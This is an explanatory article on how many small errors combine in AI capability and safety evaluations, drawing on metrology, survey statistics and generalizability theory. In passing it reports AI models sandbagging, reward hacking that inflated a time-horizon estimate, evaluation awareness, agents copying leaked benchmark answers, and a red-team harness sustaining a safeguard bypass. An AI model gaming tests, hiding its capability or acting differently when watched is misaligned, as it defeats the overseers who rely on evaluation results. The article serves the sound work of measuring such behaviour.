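# Combining many small threats to validity in AI capability and safety evaluations

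## What an evaluation score is meant to show, and what can distort it

An AI evaluation tests a model to support a statement about it, called the *target claim*. The evaluator gives the model a set of tasks, scores the output and reports a number. A developer may use the number to decide whether to release the model, or a company may use it to choose between two products. Regulators use such numbers too. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks (published sets of tasks with a fixed scoring rule) as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025, *Measurement to Meaning*). The *total error* is the difference, from all sources combined, between the evaluation's result and the truth of the target claim.

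Older evaluations mostly asked a model a question and judged its answer. Many now test agents, which use tools and work through a task over many steps. An agent's *harness* is the prompts, tools, memory and control software around the model. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that work at a command line, treats the model, harness, execution environment, permissions and computing budget all as parts of what is being tested. A score therefore reflects the whole configuration, and each part can introduce error.

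### One test from start to finish

τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark from the company Sierra, can serve as the example. The agent plays a customer-service worker: it talks with a customer, looks up and changes bookings in a database, and has to keep to a written policy. A second language model plays the customer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, searched the logs of 13 models on the benchmark's 50 tasks, partly by hand and partly with judge models, which are language models that score another model's output. They found faults in 25 tasks. Nine conflicted with the airline's own policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. When they dropped the 25 tasks, the average share of tasks that a model completed in five attempts out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Faulty tasks usually pull a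 score down in this way. Part of the rise follows from the method, though: the search went through failed runs, so it could turn up tasks that were unfairly hard but not tasks that were unfairly easy.

Tasks can also be unfairly easy because of contamination or reward hacking, both of which push scores up. *Contamination* means that test tasks or answers were in the model's training data, or that the model can find them during the test. Kirgis and colleagues cite web-browsing agents that came across a benchmark's dataset online and copied the answers. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the intended task. *Terminal Agents* cites an audit in which 16% of tasks across five command-line benchmarks allowed such shortcuts.

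A set of tasks can also measure something other than what its makers intended, and the resulting error has no usual direction. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that model rankings on benchmarks for the same safety concept often correlate weakly. This might mean only that "bias" or "refusal" covers several distinct things. That explanation is less convincing for BBQ-accuracy, which is often the only measure of social bias that developers report with a new commercial model. Its rankings correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks.

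After choosing the tasks, the evaluator writes a prompt and picks a harness. Mistakes at this stage usually lower the score, because a model can easily fail when it lacks a tool or a clear instruction. *Elicitation* is the effort an evaluator makes to draw out a model's ability or behaviour, and too little of it is called under-elicitation. Researchers at Transluce, an AI research group, raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing Python packages that the default harness lacked. The harness affects scores on coding tests more than any other choice in the set-up, according to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*.

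Every run also needs a *budget*, a limit on the tokens (small pieces of text), attempts, time or money that the model may use. A tight limit cuts off runs that would have succeeded, so the score again understates what the model can do. A memory limit on the test machine can have the same effect. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes software containers whose hard memory limit equals their guaranteed allocation, so that a brief spike in memory use ends a run that was otherwise going well. The company ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six resource configurations to test how much such settings matter.

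The evaluator then calls a particular version of the model, often through an outside provider. Epoch AI, which runs benchmarks independently of the developers, sent the same questions to several open models through different providers. It ran into rate-limit errors, empty responses, and answers that were cut off because the provider allowed fewer tokens than it advertised. One provider did not receive the setting for reasoning effort, so three levels of effort gave the same performance. Such faults mostly lower scores, and they were more common with newly released models than with established ones. Scores can also vary within a developer's own service. MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on τ-Bench between two ways of calling its model.

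During the run, the model may refuse a task, which the scorer will count as a failure, or it may sandbag, which means underperform on purpose. Both lower the measured capability. *Evaluation awareness*, in which a model recognises or appears to recognise that it is being tested, can shift behaviour in either direction.

Scoring errors can also distort a result. On τ-Bench, a data-type error made the grader reject correct cancellations. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, checked 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures and judged 23 of the verdicts (15.3%) wrong. In 16 cases the scorer had rejected an acceptable result, and in seven the task was broken. Because they sampled only recorded failures, they could not find runs that had wrongly passed. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives an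 example of runs that wrongly passed. METR, an independent evaluator, estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. GPT-5.4's time horizon would have been about 13 hours based on the raw results, but it was about 6 hours after reviewers disqualified successes that came from reward hacking.

Finally, someone uses the score to judge how the system will perform in real use. An airline might take a good τ-Bench score as a sign that the agent is ready for its customers, but some customers will argue for exceptions to its policy. Kirgis and colleagues took 13 sound tasks in which the simulated customer does this, and counted how often each agent gave in and broke the policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal headline scores, yet GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often. Conclusions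 about use tend to be too favourable, as in this case, although a product with a better harness or a larger budget than the test allowed can also outperform its score.

### Bias, variance, reliability and validity

Repeating a test reduces some of these errors but not *bias*, which is error that consistently pushes a result in one direction. The faulty τ-Bench grader, for example, would reject a correct cancellation every time. Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, give another example, from programs that sort face photographs by person. One program had an accuracy score of 0.73 on the full set of 400 photographs of 40 people. Binette and Reiter then simulated 20,000 smaller tests, each using the photographs of ten people drawn at random, and the program's scores averaged 0.90. The scores were higher because ten people offer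 far fewer chances to confuse one person with another than forty do, and repeating the small test would not correct this. A second program, with a true score of 0.87, scored lower than the first in 66% of the simulations.

*Variance* is scatter that comes from sampled or arbitrary choices, and averaging over those choices reduces it. Epoch AI ran the open model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, with several prompts and several settings for output randomness. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The differences were not statistically significant, and repeats of a single implementation varied within the same range. This spread is unsurprising because the standard error for a score near 77% on 198 questions is about three percentage points.

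*Reliability* is how much a result stays the same when incidental choices change. GPQA-Diamond is fairly reliable. Although testers use their own prompts and settings, Epoch AI found that the scores developers report match those from independent runs.

*Validity* is how well a result supports the target claim. A test can be reliable without being valid, since a model might get the same GPQA-Diamond score every week and still be a poor research assistant. Salaudeen and colleagues take their definition from the professional standards for educational and psychological testing, in which validity concerns the interpretation and use of a score. In their example, a system solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, which is reasonable evidence that it can also answer linear-algebra questions from a textbook but weak evidence that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert.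 A claim needs more evidence the further it is from what was measured. Textbook accuracy is a *criterion*, which an evaluator can measure directly, while reasoning is a *construct*, an abstract quality that can only be measured through proxies.

Salaudeen and colleagues sort that evidence under five headings. Content validity concerns whether the tasks cover the subject, and criterion validity whether the scores agree with an accepted standard or predict a later outcome. Construct validity concerns whether the test measures the intended quality and nothing else. External validity concerns whether the results carry over to other settings, and consequential validity concerns the effects of using the test.

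### Four kinds of target claim

OpenAI's May 2026 playbook divides the claims that outside evaluators usually test into three kinds and matches each to a harness. A claim of *capability under strong elicitation* is that a system can complete tasks of some type when the set-up draws out its strongest credible performance. The evaluator needs the best harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use, and if scores are still rising at the largest budget, the result is only a lower bound. A claim of *controlled comparison* is that one system outperforms another under shared conditions. Testing it requires fixed tasks, scoring and budget, and either one shared harness or a small set of standard ones chosen in advance. A claim of *safeguard robustness* is that the protections around a model hold against a certain kind of attacker, so the evaluator has to mount the strongest credible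 attack within that attacker's means. Experts at the UK's AI Security Institute did this with GPT-5.5 by building a custom harness that kept a safeguard-bypassing pattern in place across conversation turns.

OpenAI asks outsiders who test its models to include a run through Codex, its own agent software. The distinction between the claims does not depend on that request. Epoch AI makes much the same distinction, using a standard harness to compare models and leading commercial products to find out what the best models can do.

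A fourth kind of claim, which the playbook expressly leaves open, is about how a model tends to behave in use, such as how often a customer-service agent breaks policy or whether a model deceives the people it works for. Strong elicitation can be the wrong method for testing these claims, because it shows what an expert can get out of a model and gives little evidence of what ordinary users will encounter. Evaluation awareness is also most troublesome for these claims, because good conduct in a test that the model seems to have recognised is weak evidence about its conduct elsewhere. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 reason to think that high scores might block its deployment. The model still answered correctly, but reviewers of its reasoning found moderate or stronger signs of awareness in 52% of those samples, compared with none in the comparison samples.

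How much error a flaw causes depends on what the score is used to claim. Suppose that two models score 40% and 30% with the same simple harness, but would score 60% and 50% with the best harness for each. As a measure of capability, the first model's score is 20 points too low. If that model completes 50% of such tasks in the product customers use, its score is ten points too low as a forecast of use. The comparison between the models has no error, but only because the simple harness lowers both scores by the same 20 points. When the effect of one choice depends on another, which statisticians call an *interaction*, even the ranking can be wrong.

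| Flaw | Best capability | Comparison of models | Safeguard robustness | Behaviour in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak shared harness | Score too low | Ranking survives if all models lose about equally | Attack too weak, so safeguards look too strong | No error if users have the same harness |
| Tight token budget | Score too low | Favours models that use few tokens | Safeguards look too strong if attackers can spend more | No error if users face the same limit |
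| Refusals count as failures | Score too low | Penalises the more cautious model | Refusals are part of what the test is about | Refusals are part of what the test is about |
| Reward hacking counts as success | Score too high | Favours the model that takes more shortcuts | A sham success makes safeguards look too weak | The shortcut is itself a behaviour to record |
| Model recognises the test | Too low if the model holds back | Ranking shifts if models differ in this | Safeguards look too strong if the model refuses more under test | Behaviour may look better than it is |

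If $s$ is the score and $\theta_c$ is the true value of the quantity that claim $c$ is about, the total error is $s - \theta_c$, which is undefined until $c$ is specified. Binette and Reiter borrow a practice from clinical trials in which the evaluator, before choosing a method, defines the *estimand*, the exact quantity to estimate. An estimand has four parts: the population of cases, the way of collecting and handling data, the metric, and the rule for combining measurements into one summary. In their language-model example, which uses a benchmark of formatting instructions, Llama 2 7B beat Mistral 7B Instruct on easy questions, 88% to 80%, and lost on hard ones, 36% to 45%. On those figures, Llama leads overall only if easy questions make up more than about 53% of the mix, so which model is better depends on the population of questions users will ask.

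### Validity checks in practice, and the combined error

Many benchmark papers don't justify the claims they base on their scores. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these papers, 78.2% defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, and nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what was intended, and even an argument that the design better captured what users want could count as evidence. Just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. The percentages are imprecise because reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

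Errors that look negligible one at a time may not be negligible together. Epoch AI remarks that many of the variables in a test seem not to matter in isolation but "can add up quickly over the whole stack", though it did not measure their combined effect. Suppose that six choices each move a score by two points, too little to detect on a test of 198 questions. If all six lower the score and do not interact, the score is twelve points too low. If three raise it and three lower it, the total error is close to zero. An evaluator who varies one choice at a time and finds no significant effect each time cannot tell these two cases apart.

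## The statistics of adding up separate errors

Most real cases lie somewhere between errors that all add up and errors that cancel out, and one formula covers the whole range. Suppose that an evaluation has $k$ sources of error. Source $j$ shifts the score by a fixed bias $b_j$ and also adds random scatter $\varepsilon_j$, which averages zero over many repetitions of the test. The total error is then

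$$s-\theta_c=\sum_{j=1}^{k} b_j+\sum_{j=1}^{k}\varepsilon_j .$$

A score that is five points too low is as wrong as one that is five points too high, so statisticians square the error before they average it. The result is the *mean squared error* (MSE). Squaring the right-hand side produces the square of the summed biases, the square of the summed scatter, and a cross term between them. The cross term averages zero because the scatter does, which leaves

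$$\text{MSE}=\Big(\sum_j b_j\Big)^2+\sum_j\sigma_j^2+2\sum_{j<l}\operatorname{Cov}(\varepsilon_j,\varepsilon_l).$$

Here $\sigma_j^2$ is the variance of $\varepsilon_j$, and the last sum runs over every pair of sources. The *covariance* of a pair is positive when the two errors tend to rise and fall together, negative when one tends to offset the other, and zero when they are independent. The square root of the MSE gives a typical size for the total error, in the units of the score.

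Evaluators usually know only that a flaw probably shifts the score by a couple of points, up or down, which is too little to subtract the bias. They can instead treat the unknown bias as a draw from a probability distribution that represents their uncertainty. The formula still applies, with the spread of that distribution in place of $\sigma_j$. The covariances then represent how strongly the evaluator expects the biases to push the score in the same direction.

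### Six threats of two points

Suppose six threats each have a typical size of two points, with no known direction. If they are independent, their variances of 4 add up to 24, and the typical total error is $\sqrt{24}$, or 4.9 points. If all six push the score the same way, it is 12 points. If every pair instead has a correlation of 0.3 (correlation is covariance rescaled to run from −1 to 1), each of the fifteen pairs adds $2\times0.3\times4=2.4$ to the variance, or 36 in all. The total variance is then 60 and the typical error 7.7 points. Although a correlation of 0.3 is weak, it adds more to the total here than the six threats' own variances do.

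Correlation matters more as the list of threats grows. For twenty threats of two points each, the same three calculations give 8.9, 23 and 40 points.

Errors are correlated when they share a cause. An evaluator who is short of time may keep the default harness, write a plain prompt and set a low token budget, all of which tend to lower the score. Many other common faults in capability tests also lower scores, although contamination and reward hacking will offset some of this. If four of the six threats lower a score by two points each and the other two raise it by two points each, the score ends up four points too low. Evaluators have no reason to expect the upward and downward errors to cancel in general.

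Whether small threats deserve attention also depends on how the errors are correlated. An evaluation might have one error of six points and five of one point. If the errors are independent, the typical total is 6.4 points, so the five small ones hardly matter and the evaluator should work on the large one. If they all shift the score in the same direction, the total is 11 points, and the small ones account for nearly half.

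### Why more data can mislead

Evaluators who report uncertainty usually report a 95% confidence interval, which is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If sampling is the only source of error, such intervals contain the truth in 95% of repeated tests. This share is the interval's *coverage*. A fixed bias $b$ moves the centre of the interval away from the truth, and with a standard error of $\sigma$ the coverage becomes

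$$\Phi\!\left(1.96-\frac{b}{\sigma}\right)-\Phi\!\left(-1.96-\frac{b}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. Only the ratio of bias to standard error matters. Adding test items shrinks the standard error and leaves the bias alone, so the ratio grows and the coverage falls. For a model that solves half of its tasks, with a bias of three points, the figures are these:

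| Test items | Standard error (points) | Typical total error (points) | Coverage of a nominal 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 83% |
| 625 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 68% |
| 2,500 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 15% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 3.0 | under 0.01% |

The extra items bring the score slightly closer to the truth, as the third column shows, but they make the interval around it less likely to contain the truth. With 280 items, the evaluator reports an interval of about six points either way, which contains the true score most of the time. With 2,500 items, the interval is two points either way and usually misses the true score. Researchers have measured a fall in coverage in data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers.

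An evaluator can widen the interval to account for bias. If a bias of three points is typical but its direction is unknown, the 95% interval should be about ±8.3 points with 280 items and ±6.2 with 2,500. Adding more items can never narrow it below ±5.9. Once the standard error is well below the plausible bias, spending on a second harness or on human checks of the judge model will usually improve accuracy more than spending on further items.

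### Interactions and the choice of scale

Adding errors assumes that each one has the same size regardless of the others. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks in a good set-up, but only 55 without a certain software package and only 55 with a tight token budget. With both handicaps, it solves 55 if the same five tasks fail in each case, and 50 if the handicaps affect different tasks. It might even solve only 40, because a model can sometimes get round a missing package by writing the code itself, but this takes tokens, and under the tight budget it runs out of them. An evaluator who tests each handicap separately gets 55 both times in all three cases, and so can't tell them apart.

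Six choices with two options each give 64 possible set-ups, with six separate effects and 57 possible interactions, 15 of them between pairs of choices. Changing one choice at a time from the default tests only seven set-ups and reveals none of the interactions. Many interactions will be close to zero in practice, but only runs that combine changes can show which.

Some interactions appear on one scale of measurement and vanish on another. Statisticians often convert a success rate $p$ into *log-odds*, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, because the same handicap can lower the rate by many percentage points near 50% but by only a few near 0% or 100%. For example, a handicap that halves the odds of success takes one model from 50% to 33% and another from 90% to 82%. The weaker model loses about twice as many percentage points, but both lose the same amount in log-odds, so there is no interaction on that scale.

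The sum also depends on the scale used to measure the errors. Suppose six threats would each lower a 50% score to 48% on their own, multiplying the odds by 0.92. Together they lower the score to 38%, almost exactly the twelve-point drop that simple addition gives. If they multiply the odds by the same amount for a model at 95%, they lower its score only to 92%. An error in percentage points on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to the error on another where scores are much higher or lower.

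Errors in time horizons are most naturally expressed as multiples. A fault that makes a one-hour horizon look like half an hour would probably make a ten-hour horizon look nearer five hours than nine and a half. The six-threat example still applies if we add the logarithms of the factors by which the threats change the horizon. If each threat typically changes the horizon by a factor of 1.2 in either direction, the combined factor is 1.6 if the threats are independent, 2.0 if each pair correlates at 0.3, and 3.0 if all push the same way. Reward hacking alone changed METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 by a factor of about 2.2.

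How much an error in success rates changes a time horizon depends on how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The six threats that lowered the success rate from 50% to 38% reduced the log-odds of success by 0.48. If the log-odds drop by 0.6 each time the task length doubles, that reduction is equivalent to 0.8 of a doubling, so the measured horizon is 43% too short. If the log-odds drop by only 0.3 per doubling, the measured horizon is 67% too short. Time horizons are therefore especially sensitive to small errors in scoring or elicitation when a model's success rate declines slowly with task length.

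### The uncertainty budget

Other fields faced this problem long before AI evaluators did, and three have developed their own ways to account for many errors at once. In metrology, the science of measurement, the standard rules come from *Evaluation of measurement data* (Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, 2008), known as the GUM. The guide dates back to a questionnaire that the International Bureau of Weights and Measures sent to national laboratories in the late 1970s. Almost all of the 21 that replied wanted an agreed way to combine separate uncertainties into a single total, but they disagreed about what it should be.

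The guide asks for a complete list of the components of uncertainty, with the method used to find the size of each. A *Type A* evaluation finds the size by statistical analysis of repeated observations. A *Type B* evaluation uses anything else, such as experience, and expresses it as an assumed probability distribution. Both kinds end up as standard deviations, and from then on the procedure treats them alike. If $u_j$ is the uncertainty of input $j$, and $c_j$ is how far the result moves when that input moves by one unit, the combined uncertainty $u$ follows from

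$$u^2=\sum_j c_j^2u_j^2+2\sum_{j<l}c_jc_l\operatorname{Cov}(x_j,x_l).$$

To get an interval, the metrologist multiplies $u$ by a factor that is typically between 2 and 3.

This is the variance part of the MSE formula, without the squared-bias term. The guide can omit that term because it assumes that the metrologist has made every effort to find significant systematic effects and has corrected the result for all those they recognise, so that the expected error after correction is zero.

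For example, a model might score 50% on an AI test with a standard error of three points, which is a Type A component. The evaluator thinks that the harness lowers the score by between zero and eight points and has no reason to favour any value in that range. The evaluator therefore adds four points to the score and includes the standard deviation of a flat distribution eight points wide, $8/\sqrt{12}$ or 2.3 points, as a Type B component. The combined uncertainty is $\sqrt{3^2+2.3^2}=3.8$ points, and doubling it gives a result of 54% plus or minus about 7.6 points.

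The weak point of an error budget is its list of terms, because any effect or covariance that nobody thought to include enters as zero.

### Total survey error

Survey researchers start from the stages at which a survey can go wrong. Sampling is only one of them, and the usual margin of error reflects little else. Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild, Goel and Gelman describe the other standard components in *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (2018), and each has a close counterpart in AI evaluation:

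| Error | In an election poll | In an AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Chance decides which people the pollster reaches | Chance decides which tasks enter the test |
| Frame | A telephone poll misses people without telephones | The benchmark lacks some kinds of task that users bring |
| Nonresponse | Supporters of the trailing candidate answer less often | Crashed runs drop out of the average |
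| Measurement | The wording or order of questions changes answers | The wording of the prompt changes answers |
| Specification | People understand a question differently from the pollster | The task's instructions are ambiguous |
| Change over time | Voters change their minds before election day | The provider updates the model after the test |

Missing results are easy to overlook in AI data. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, give the example of LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems that grows over time. Its table of results for 72 models on 1,055 problems is only 88.8% full, because the older models ran on earlier, smaller sets. The gaps are far from random, since the older models that have them tend to be less capable. If the later problems are harder or easier than the earlier ones, plain averages will favour one generation of models.

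Survey researchers assume a defined population and a true value that a census or an election could in principle reveal. They have no general formula for the components of error other than sampling error, and Shirani-Mehr and colleagues doubt that a useful one is possible. Measuring total survey error requires many surveys together with the true answers.

### Multiple-bias modelling

Epidemiologists often study questions whose true answers they will never learn. For example, they may have to use records of people who differ in many other ways to judge whether a chemical causes a disease. Confounding, selection of participants and measurement error can all distort such a study at once. Greenland (2005), in *Multiple‐bias modelling for analysis of observational data*, objects that conventional results reflect only random error, so readers have to judge the other biases informally. He argues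 that these judgements often fail when standard errors are small, because readers do not adequately account for the sources of uncertainty and how they interact.

His alternative is to include the biases in the statistical model. Each bias has one or more *bias parameters*, which are assumed values for the size and direction of an error that cannot be estimated from the study data. In the usual version, the analyst gives every bias parameter a probability distribution, draws a value from each, uses those values to correct the result, and adds random error. After thousands of repetitions, the spread of the corrected results shows the combined uncertainty. Because the analyst makes the corrections together, the calculation can include interactions and correlations between biases.

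A judge model provides a simple case. Let $p$ be the true success rate, $a$ the share of good answers that the judge accepts, and $r$ the share of bad answers that it rejects. The success rate that the evaluator observes is

$$q=ap+(1-r)(1-p),\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{q+r-1}{a+r-1}.$$

Suppose that $q$ is 50%. If the judge makes no mistakes, the true rate is 50%. If it rejects a tenth of the good answers and accepts no bad ones, the true rate is 56%. If it accepts a tenth of the bad answers and rejects no good ones, the true rate is 44%. All three explanations fit the scores. Even a million more tasks would only make the estimate of $q$ more precise. They would not reveal $a$ or $r$, because the scores give one equation with three unknowns (the true rate, $a$ and $r$).

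The evaluator has to get information about $a$ and $r$ from another source, such as people who regrade a sample of the answers. If the evaluator can establish only that $a$ is at least 85% and $r$ at least 90%, then the true rate lies between 44% and 59%. This range is the *identified set*, which contains every value that remains possible under the assumptions made. Adding a probability distribution for $a$ and $r$ would make some values in the range more probable than others, but that difference would come from the distribution and not from the scores.

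Mathematically, the method is close to the GUM's, since a distribution for a bias parameter serves the same purpose as a Type B evaluation, but the emphasis differs. Metrologists expect to have found and corrected the important effects, so their remaining doubt is about how good the corrections are, whereas epidemiologists expect large biases to remain and try to show how much the conclusion depends on assumptions about them. AI evaluations seem closer to the epidemiologist's situation, at least for claims about best capability, where nobody knows how much a better harness would add.

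### Stated and actual error in election polls

Whether stated uncertainties are realistic can be checked only where the truth later becomes known, as it does in elections. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues compared 4,221 polls with the results of 608 American state-level elections between 1998 and 2014. They used only polls from the last three weeks of each campaign, so that voters who changed their minds would have little effect. The typical error was about 3.5 percentage points, roughly twice what most of the reported margins of error implied. By office, in percentage points except for the coverage:

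| Office | Typical error from sampling alone | Actual typical error | Coverage of nominal 95% intervals | Average size of the bias in an election |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senator | 2.0 | 3.7 | 73% | 2.1 |
| Governor | 2.1 | 3.9 | 74% | 2.3 |
| President | 2.0 | 2.5 | 88% | 1.2 |

The squares of independent errors add, so one can subtract the square of a known error from the square of the total to find what remains. For Senate polls, the total error is 3.7 points and the sampling error is 2.0, which leaves $\sqrt{3.7^2-2.0^2} = 3.1$ points of unreported error from other sources, more than the reported sampling error.

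Across all the elections, the errors centred roughly on zero. The polls might have been unbiased but noisier than pollsters admitted, or the polls in each election might have shared a bias, with these biases cancelling out across elections. To find out which, the researchers averaged all the polls in each election. Averaging should have removed most of the error if it were only noise, but the averages still missed the results by a wide margin. Simulated polls with no bias and twice the sampling variance gave averages much closer to the truth. The researchers then fitted a model with a separate bias and a separate amount of extra variance for each election. When they checked the model on simulated polls without bias, it estimated a bias of only 0.2 points.

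Pollsters share a bias because they miss the same hard-to-reach people and use similar rules to guess who will vote, so an unexpected turnout makes them all wrong in the same direction. The biases for different offices in the same state were also correlated, with coefficients between 0.39 and 0.50. Averaging many polls does not remove a shared bias, though it makes the result look very precise. A constant bias does cancel when someone compares two polls to see whether a candidate is gaining support, just as a weak harness does not necessarily distort a comparison between models.

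Whether an error counts as bias or variance depends partly on the analyst. The polling model leaves out differences between polling firms, so these count as variance. *Survey Statistics* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, shows that including them turns part of the variance into bias of the individual poll, while the average bias for the election stays the same. A judge model's leniency can likewise count as either. If every evaluator uses the same judge, its leniency is a shared bias. If each picks a different judge at random, the differences between judges are variance, which averaging over evaluators reduces.

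The finding that real error was twice the stated error describes these polls and is not a general rule. A reader of the blog post pointed out that bias, unlike the margin of error, does not shrink as the sample grows, and a coauthor of the poll study agreed. With the 3.1 points of other error in the Senate figures, for example, a poll large enough to have a sampling error of one point would have a total error of about 3.3 points, more than three times what its margin implied.

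Shirani-Mehr and colleagues suggest that pollsters widen their margins by the average error of past elections. This would help, but the past average can be wrong when conditions change. *Polling bias and undecided voter allocations* (2017) extended their model to the 2016 presidential election and found a bias well above that of earlier presidential elections. High numbers of undecided voters accounted for a sizeable part of the increase.

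### Physical constants, and the comparison with AI

Physicists, like pollsters, have underestimated their errors, even though the constants they measure are fixed. In *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) reviewed historical measurements and recommended values of the fundamental constants and found that the reported uncertainties were consistently too small for the actual errors. They compare this to the overconfidence that psychologists find when people assess their own knowledge, and note that any estimate of possible systematic error involves some subjective judgement. A Type B evaluation depends on this kind of judgement, so a complete uncertainty budget can still produce an interval that is too narrow.

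AI evaluators probably understate their errors too. Their formulas for standard errors are much the same as the pollsters' and leave out the same kinds of error. Like pollsters, different teams also share methods. They use the same public benchmarks, often with the same harness or judge model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Epoch AI found that developers' GPQA-Diamond scores match independent runs, so large errors peculiar to one tester are unlikely. But a wrong answer key would distort all of those scores equally.

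The size of the poll errors does not carry over to AI evaluations. Pollsters get the true result within weeks and have strong reasons to correct a lean towards either party, which may be why their errors centre on zero over many elections. Evaluators get no such result for an AI model's best capability. Someone may later get a higher score with a better harness, which shows that the earlier score was too low, but nobody knows how much capability the new score still misses. Without regular correction, errors in AI evaluations could lean the same way for years. Forecasts of behaviour in use are more like polls, because the developer can in principle compare them with what happens after release.

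The comparison with physical constants is also limited because a constant has a single value. The JCGM guide requires a definition precise enough to make the measured quantity unique for practical purposes. Someone measuring a one-metre steel bar to the nearest millimetre can ignore the temperature, but measuring it to the nearest micrometre requires specifying the temperature and the air pressure. "The model's ability at programming" is similarly underspecified, because an agent's score also depends on its harness. When a quantity depends on other conditions, the guide advises measuring that dependence, which for an AI agent would mean reporting how its score changes with the harness and the budget.

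## Experiments that vary several choices at once

To find out how a score depends on several choices, an evaluator can run a *crossed design*, which combines every option for one choice with every option for the others. For example, 200 test items, five prompts and three judge models make 3,000 combinations. The evaluator can then measure how much scores differ on average between prompts and between judges. The evaluator can also detect interactions, such as a prompt that lowers one judge's scores but not the others'.

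### From a pilot to a projected error

The standard method for analysing such data is *generalizability theory*. Cronbach and colleagues set it out in 1972, and it became common in educational testing, where a pupil's mark can depend on the questions in the exam and on who grades it. The evaluator first runs a crossed pilot study and splits the scatter in its scores into *variance components*, one for each source. When a single model is under test, a simplified version of the theory writes each score as a sum:

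$$Y_{ivm}=\mu+a_i+p_v+j_m+(ap)_{iv}+(aj)_{im}+(pj)_{vm}+e_{ivm}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the model's average over all the items, prompts and judges that the evaluator might have used. The next three terms are the easiness of item $i$, the effect of prompt $v$ and the leniency of judge $m$. The terms in brackets are interactions, such as a judge's unusual strictness about one item. The last term, $e$, is the remaining scatter, including differences between repeated runs. Statistical software estimates the variance of each term. For example, if the judges' averages over the same answers differ by more than the remaining scatter can explain, the excess is the judge component.

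The evaluator then projects the variance of the average score for a new evaluation with $N$ items, $V$ prompts, $M$ judges and $R$ repeats:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar Y)=\frac{\sigma_a^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_p^2}{V}+\frac{\sigma_j^2}{M}+\frac{\sigma_{ap}^2}{NV}+\frac{\sigma_{aj}^2}{NM}+\frac{\sigma_{pj}^2}{VM}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{NVMR}.$$

The formula divides each component by the number of separate draws that the evaluation averages over. For example, the judge component shrinks only when the evaluation uses more judges, and adding items does not reduce it.

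Suppose a pilot finds standard deviations of 40 points between items, 2 between prompts, 4 between judges, 15 for the item-by-judge interaction and 20 for the remaining scatter, with no other interactions. An evaluation with 400 items, one prompt, one judge and no repeats then has a standard error of 5.1 points. An evaluator who looked only at the spread of the 400 scores would report 2.4 points, because the single prompt and judge shift every score by the same amount. Doubling the items would lower the true standard error to 4.8. Having a second judge score the original 400 answers would lower it to 4.1, with the same number of judge calls as doubling the items.

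The projection can be no better than the pilot, and pilots often include only a few options. If judges' leniency is normally distributed, the 95% interval for a variance estimated from three judges runs from about a quarter of the estimate to about 40 times it.

### Total Evaluation Error

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applies this method to language models. The preprint calls its framework Total Evaluation Error, after total survey error. The framework treats items and prompts as random draws from larger populations. It treats judges as deliberate choices, but still includes the differences between them in the projected error. It counts a different harness as a different prompt.

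The first application uses AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the non-profit MLCommons. Messing took four models' responses to 36 of its demonstration prompts and removed three refusals, which left 141 items. Three judge models rated whether each response was safe, with five versions of the judging prompt and eight repeats. Differences between the judges account for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, the item-by-judge interaction for 16.7% and the prompt-by-judge interaction for 12.4%. Differences between items within a hazard category add 20.8%, and the wording of the judging prompt on its own adds less than 0.5%. The disagreement comes mostly from the borderline cases, which were about 6% of the total. When Messing left out each judge in turn, the judge terms still made up 68% to 83% of the variance, so no single judge caused the disagreement.

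Given these shares, doubling the number of judges would reduce the standard error by about 20%, if the new judges differ as much as the first three. Doubling the items would reduce it by about 10%, and doubling the prompts by about 3%. Messing projects that using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each lowers the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The full design, at 120 times the cost, lowers it by only another 5%. An evaluator who cannot spend more could lower the standard error by 9% by using fewer items and more judges.

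The result is very different for MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, which has an answer key and so needs no judge. Messing gave 200 questions to three models with four prompts. Differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance, and all the prompt terms together made up 2.7%. Average accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across the prompts. An evaluator in this position should spend the budget on new questions first, then on new prompts, and hardly ever on repeats. In simulations with equal budgets, asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as the allocation based on the projection.

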